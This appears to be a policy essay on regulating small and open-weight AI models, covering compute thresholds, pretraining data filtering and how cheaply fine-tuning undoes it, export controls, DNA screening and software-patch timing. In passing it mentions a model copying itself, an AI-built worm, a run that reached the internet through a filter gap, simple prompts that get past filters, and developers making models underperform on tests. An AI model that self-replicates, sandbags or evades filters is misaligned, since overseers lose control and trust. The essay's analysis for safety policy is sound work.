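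A week earlier its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token, so a lower figure is better. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity accounts for better training methods, because they lower a model's perplexity. Perplexity is a good measure of pretraining, but reinforcement learning and better tools can later make a model far more dangerous while hardly changing its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore push companies towards those methods.

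### Projects that change level halfway

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the project at level 3. The best model the laboratory has tested took 10^25 FLOP, and its training methods have become three times as efficient since then. At the end of pretraining, the new model has 3.6 times the effective compute of the old one, so the fourfold rule doesn't yet require a test.

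Reinforcement learning then adds a fifth to the FLOP count, for a total of about 1.4 × 10^25. But if it improves the model as much as five times more pretraining would, the low end of the range that Heim and Koessler cite, effective compute rises to 18 times that of the old model. The project would then have passed the testing points at 4 and 16 times, and probably produced the laboratory's most capable model yet, which belongs at level 4. Someone tracking only FLOP would have missed this, because the total is still a seventh of the level 4 line.

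Effective compute is an estimate, and a laboratory can learn how much reinforcement learning has helped only by testing the model. It should therefore also test on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly during reinforcement learning, and whenever somebody gives the model a new tool or a new kind of data. For small projects, testing after these changes is more important than testing on a schedule, because connecting a fine-tuned model on a student's computer to an email account takes a minute and can move it from level 1 to level 2.

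A project can also change level without anyone deciding it should. OpenAI's September run had approval as work without internet access, but for a few hours it had access through a gap in the filter. A review before the run would have caught this only if the reviewers had found the gap.

Moving to a higher level in the middle of a run disrupts work. After OpenAI raised its security requirements in August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to better-protected systems. A team in that position will be tempted to argue that its model hasn't reached the higher level. The simplest remedy is to start any run that might reach level 4 under level 4 rules and let the committee relax them if the tests are reassuring. The laboratory will sometimes use more protection than it needed, but its staff will never have to choose between meeting a deadline and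 reporting a test result honestly.

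## What protects against systems too small for any threshold?

Nothing reliably stops a person from running a downloaded model at home, and most writers on AI policy don't think governments should try. Protection has to come mainly from the companies that decide which models to publish, from suppliers of things an attacker can't download, and from people who repair software or prepare for emergencies. The best-studied technical safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, but at present somebody with suitable data can undo it for less than $100.

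### Why not watch every computer?

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes five kinds of AI that can escape rules designed for big data centres, under the acronym SHADOW: small, hidden (unknown to regulators), augmented (given more abilities by better prompts, tools or fine-tuning), decentralised (using computing spread over scattered machines) and open-weight. Decentralised computing was a minor worry at the time, since Akash, one marketplace for it, offered only 85 A100 chips. The other four have become more pressing, as the worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 showed.

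Kembery also explains that enforcement gets much harder because new tools can make an old model dangerous, and people can run it on hardware they bought years ago. A regulator therefore can't assume that older models are harmless and watch only the frontier, but has to worry about every capable model ever published.

Well over a billion personal computers are in use, so monitoring software with even a low error rate would report many innocent people. If, to use invented numbers, software on a billion computers wrongly reported one owner in 10,000 each year, the police would have 100,000 innocent people to investigate, while a careful criminal would have removed the software or disconnected the machine. The software would also have to read what people type, because how hard a chip is working is a poor sign of misuse. Ordinary jobs often need more computing than fraud does. Many people run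 models at home to keep medical or legal questions private. Even Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would ban the largest training runs, think that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong.

A minority would put the controls into the hardware. In his Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for governments to track all graphics chips sold. A stricter version would require manufacturers to make graphics cards that run a large model only if it carries an approved signature, much as a games console runs only approved games. The card would check the signature, so nobody would need to read what the owner types.

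Critics object that whoever approved the signatures would have great power over what people may compute, and that the cards already in people's homes have no such lock. New locks might not last long. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that gamers could buy them. It soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed it from most of the others. Recognising a language model would probably be harder than recognising mining, because games and photo editors now do much the same arithmetic as language models.

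### The decision to publish a model

Hardly anyone trains a capable small model alone and from scratch. The important ones come from companies such as Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, or from people who fine-tune those companies' models. A fairly small number of release decisions each year therefore determines most of what AI on a home computer can do.

A useful test before release has to include what a hostile user would do to the model afterwards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger version for biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level in both fields. This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. But it measures only what OpenAI's researchers could do with the methods of 2025, and other people can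 try again each year with better tools.

Tests also protect people only if the leading developers run them and act on the results. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names four Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, as examples of capable open-weight models. He argues that an American ban on open weights would leave users worldwide with those models and no American alternative. Instead, he wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards. The United States could then share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. A narrower bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new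 bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Hedlin is right that an American ban wouldn't remove Chinese models from anyone's computer. But his alternative depends on safeguards that keep working after a model is released, and nobody has good ones yet. He also suggests that the leading closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their outputs. That would probably help open models catch up faster, leaving everyone else less time to prepare.

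### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards added after training are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model never trained on a subject would be harder to make harmful. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. The strictest version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. The full two-stage filter took less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

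The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on unrelated subjects. On questions related to biological weapons, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. (Multiple-choice scores were less informative. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent.)

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such training, while the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000. That is a big improvement, but the whole attack takes only about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200, a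 recent data-centre chip, and costs about $50.

Hazardous text may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used, together with its test questions and companion sets for other fields, cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably need more expertise. However, a filtered model can also use hazardous text in a prompt, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, blocked this. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

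The need for data is a weaker safeguard for biological design tools, because databases of viral proteins are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Leaving these proteins out hurt the larger models more. From the smallest model to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only about 36 per cent as much as those trained with them at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much.

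Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The filter also mainly reduced performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed the ability to predict mutations in the influenza family. That is a serious gap, since influenza has caused several pandemics.

A newer method makes the missing knowledge harder to add back. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text but interrupted the training with steps that made them worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medical research as a stand-in for that subject. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Nobody has shown that this factor carries over to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but if it did, undoing the safeguard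 would cost about $1,000 instead of $50. That cost might put off a curious teenager but not an organised group.

All these methods require a judgment about what counts as dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents and discarding those documents wastes good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine knowledge of a subject to some of a model's parameters during training and erase those parameters afterwards. This method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does, and a developer could keep the complete version for trusted biologists.

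Filtering training data will probably do much less against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing a good one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests.

Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a government could use the same methods to remove a massacre or an opposition party from a model's knowledge. Anyone who filtered a popular public dataset could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing what they remove, but in biology that would give attackers the collection they need. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents.

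### Export controls on models

A government can restrict access to a model while its developer still controls it, though the restriction can cut off more users than it targets. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, requiring a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

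Nobody can switch off a published model, and people in every country can download it as soon as it is posted on a public website. American export rules generally exempt published information. A rule from January 2025, since withdrawn, would have required licences to export the parameters of some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it did not cover open-weight models.

Khawam thinks that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones come before publication and include advanced chips, unpublished parameters, and access to closed models whose outputs could train a competitor. A government could also forbid its own companies to publish certain models, but that would be closer to censorship than to trade policy, and in the United States it would probably be challenged in court. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon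 under its export rules. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

### Things an attacker can't download

Someone who designs a virus on a laptop still needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. Since 2009, a group of leading suppliers has compared orders with the genes of dangerous organisms and checked customers' identities. Governments can supervise these companies far more easily than a billion computers, and the checks work whether the design came from a small model, a large one or a textbook.

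Screening DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening can also miss threats because AI can make designs that don't resemble known ones. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft found that screening software missed many toxins that AI tools had redesigned, although after an update it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening has been voluntary in most countries, and some laboratories now own machines that make short pieces of DNA. Requiring every supplier and every maker of such machines to screen would be cheap compared with most of the alternatives.

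### What can defenders do with 6 to 12 months?

Frontier abilities take time to reach home computers, and during that delay a laboratory can alert the people at risk and use its own model to help them. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers can also run many more copies of a model than attackers can, which helps even when the attackers' model is just as good. But preparation can start only once somebody notices the ability, and developers may miss some abilities until after release.

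Software repair shows how much the length of the delay matters. Suppose a laboratory's model finds a flaw in a popular program and the maker takes three months to fix it, about the time that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives companies before it publishes the details. After that, half of the remaining updatable machines install the fix each month, but 5 per cent of all machines never update. If attackers get an equal model after a given number of months (three or more), then

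share still vulnerable = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^(months − 3)

| Delay | Where a similar delay applies | Vulnerable machines, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | open models on a server, low estimate for hacking | 525,000 |
| 6 months | home computer, short tests, low estimate | 169,000 |
| 12 months | home computer, short tests, high estimate | 52,000 |
| 24 months | home computer, long tasks, rough estimate | 50,000 |

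The update rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Extending the delay from 6 months to 12 cuts the number of vulnerable machines by more than two-thirds, but a second year reduces it very little further. By then, the machines left are those that never update, such as cheap TV boxes, which their owners have to replace or disconnect. With a delay of 6 months, fixing the flaw one month sooner would protect another 59,000 machines.

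In practice there are far too many flaws to treat each one this carefully. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, a surge that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of them, a share that has stayed steady. At the 2026 pace, 57,000 to 114,000 new flaws would appear in 6 to 12 months, and attackers would exploit roughly 800 to 1,600 of them. Defenders could easily keep up if they knew which flaws these would be, but they can only make an educated guess.

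Fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public list of AI discoveries. Maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4 per cent, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that were still unfixed. Many maintainers are volunteers, so a laboratory that wants to use its lead well may do more good by paying for repairs than by reporting another thousand flaws.

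Publishing a fix also starts a second, much shorter race between users installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw it reveals. GLM-5.3 turned a public Firefox fix into a working attack in as little as 12 hours, so anyone who waits a month to update is already exposed to attacks made with models that people can download today. Automatic updates help more at this stage than a longer lead.

In biology, defenders can do less with the same 6 to 12 months. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. That was exceptionally fast, and their makers knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders who learn only that a model can design pathogens wouldn't know which one to expect. They would have time to tighten DNA screening and buy masks, but probably not to prepare a vaccine.

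### Living with capable small models

Puri found that one chip could run most of the deception campaigns he studied. He considers four alternatives to rules about compute and has doubts about all of them.

| Alternative | How it would help | Puri's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing abilities | regulators examine models that deceive or persuade well, whatever their size | tests go out of date, need a very skilled regulator, and dishonest developers can make a model underperform |
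| Defensive AI | models detect cloned voices or repair software | a weapon may be easier to make than a vaccine, and many firms can't afford good defences |
| Filters and watermarks | filters block harmful outputs, and hidden marks identify synthetic ones | a fraudulent sales call looks like an honest one, and simple prompts get past filters |
| Social resilience | the public learns to spot deception, and officials guard key materials and datasets | it needs money and cooperation across many sectors, and the weak points are hard to find |

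Filters and watermarks are the weakest of these protections against a model running on someone's own computer, because the owner can often remove them. They are more useful on commercial services, which many careless criminals will keep using. Testing can identify a dangerous small model but can't retrieve it after release.

Resilience doesn't depend on knowing which model an attacker used. A company that rings back on a known number before moving money can stop a voice-cloning fraud without recognising that the voice is fake. A hospital with offline backups can recover from a worm whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Neither measure would do much against a system that had escaped human control and could adapt to each new defence.

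Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. They favour a broad mix of defences, of which aligning the models is only one part, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on these questions. Their view follows from their belief that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does and, if they are right, people and organisations need attention first.

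It is harder to establish that resilience is the most neglected defence. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". That would be an enormous sum for a neglected field, but the $25 billion commitment the foundation announced in October 2025 also covered medical research, and committed money isn't necessarily spent. Businesses and governments also spend around $200 billion a year on computer security. The claim of neglect is more convincing for the volunteers who maintain free software and for pandemic preparedness than for defence in general.

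### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Large American laboratories sell access to closed models and lose business to free models that run on a customer's own computer. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the laboratories' warnings come just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their commercial lead. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accuses them outright of trying to maintain market dominance, and points out that the companies calling for a slowdown in September were still buying computing power, preparing new models and getting ready to sell shares to the public.

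That conflict of interest is real, but supporters of open-weight models have one too. *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Su, 2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others urged American policymakers to leave open-weight models alone. Nvidia makes the graphics cards people use to run those models. Global Times, which published both articles, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper group, and China makes most of the best open models.

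Much of the evidence comes from outside the AI laboratories. UK AISI, a government body, measured how quickly open models catch up at hacking. University researchers built the worm that spread through a simulated company, and a non-profit showed that a 27-billion-parameter model could copy itself. Anthropic's studies of GLM-5.3's safeguards and of models on TV boxes deserve more suspicion, and other researchers should repeat them.

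Large laboratories have a commercial interest in a ban on open-weight models because it would remove their cheapest competitors, so legislators should demand strong independent evidence before passing one. DNA screening and faster software updates would give those laboratories no such advantage.
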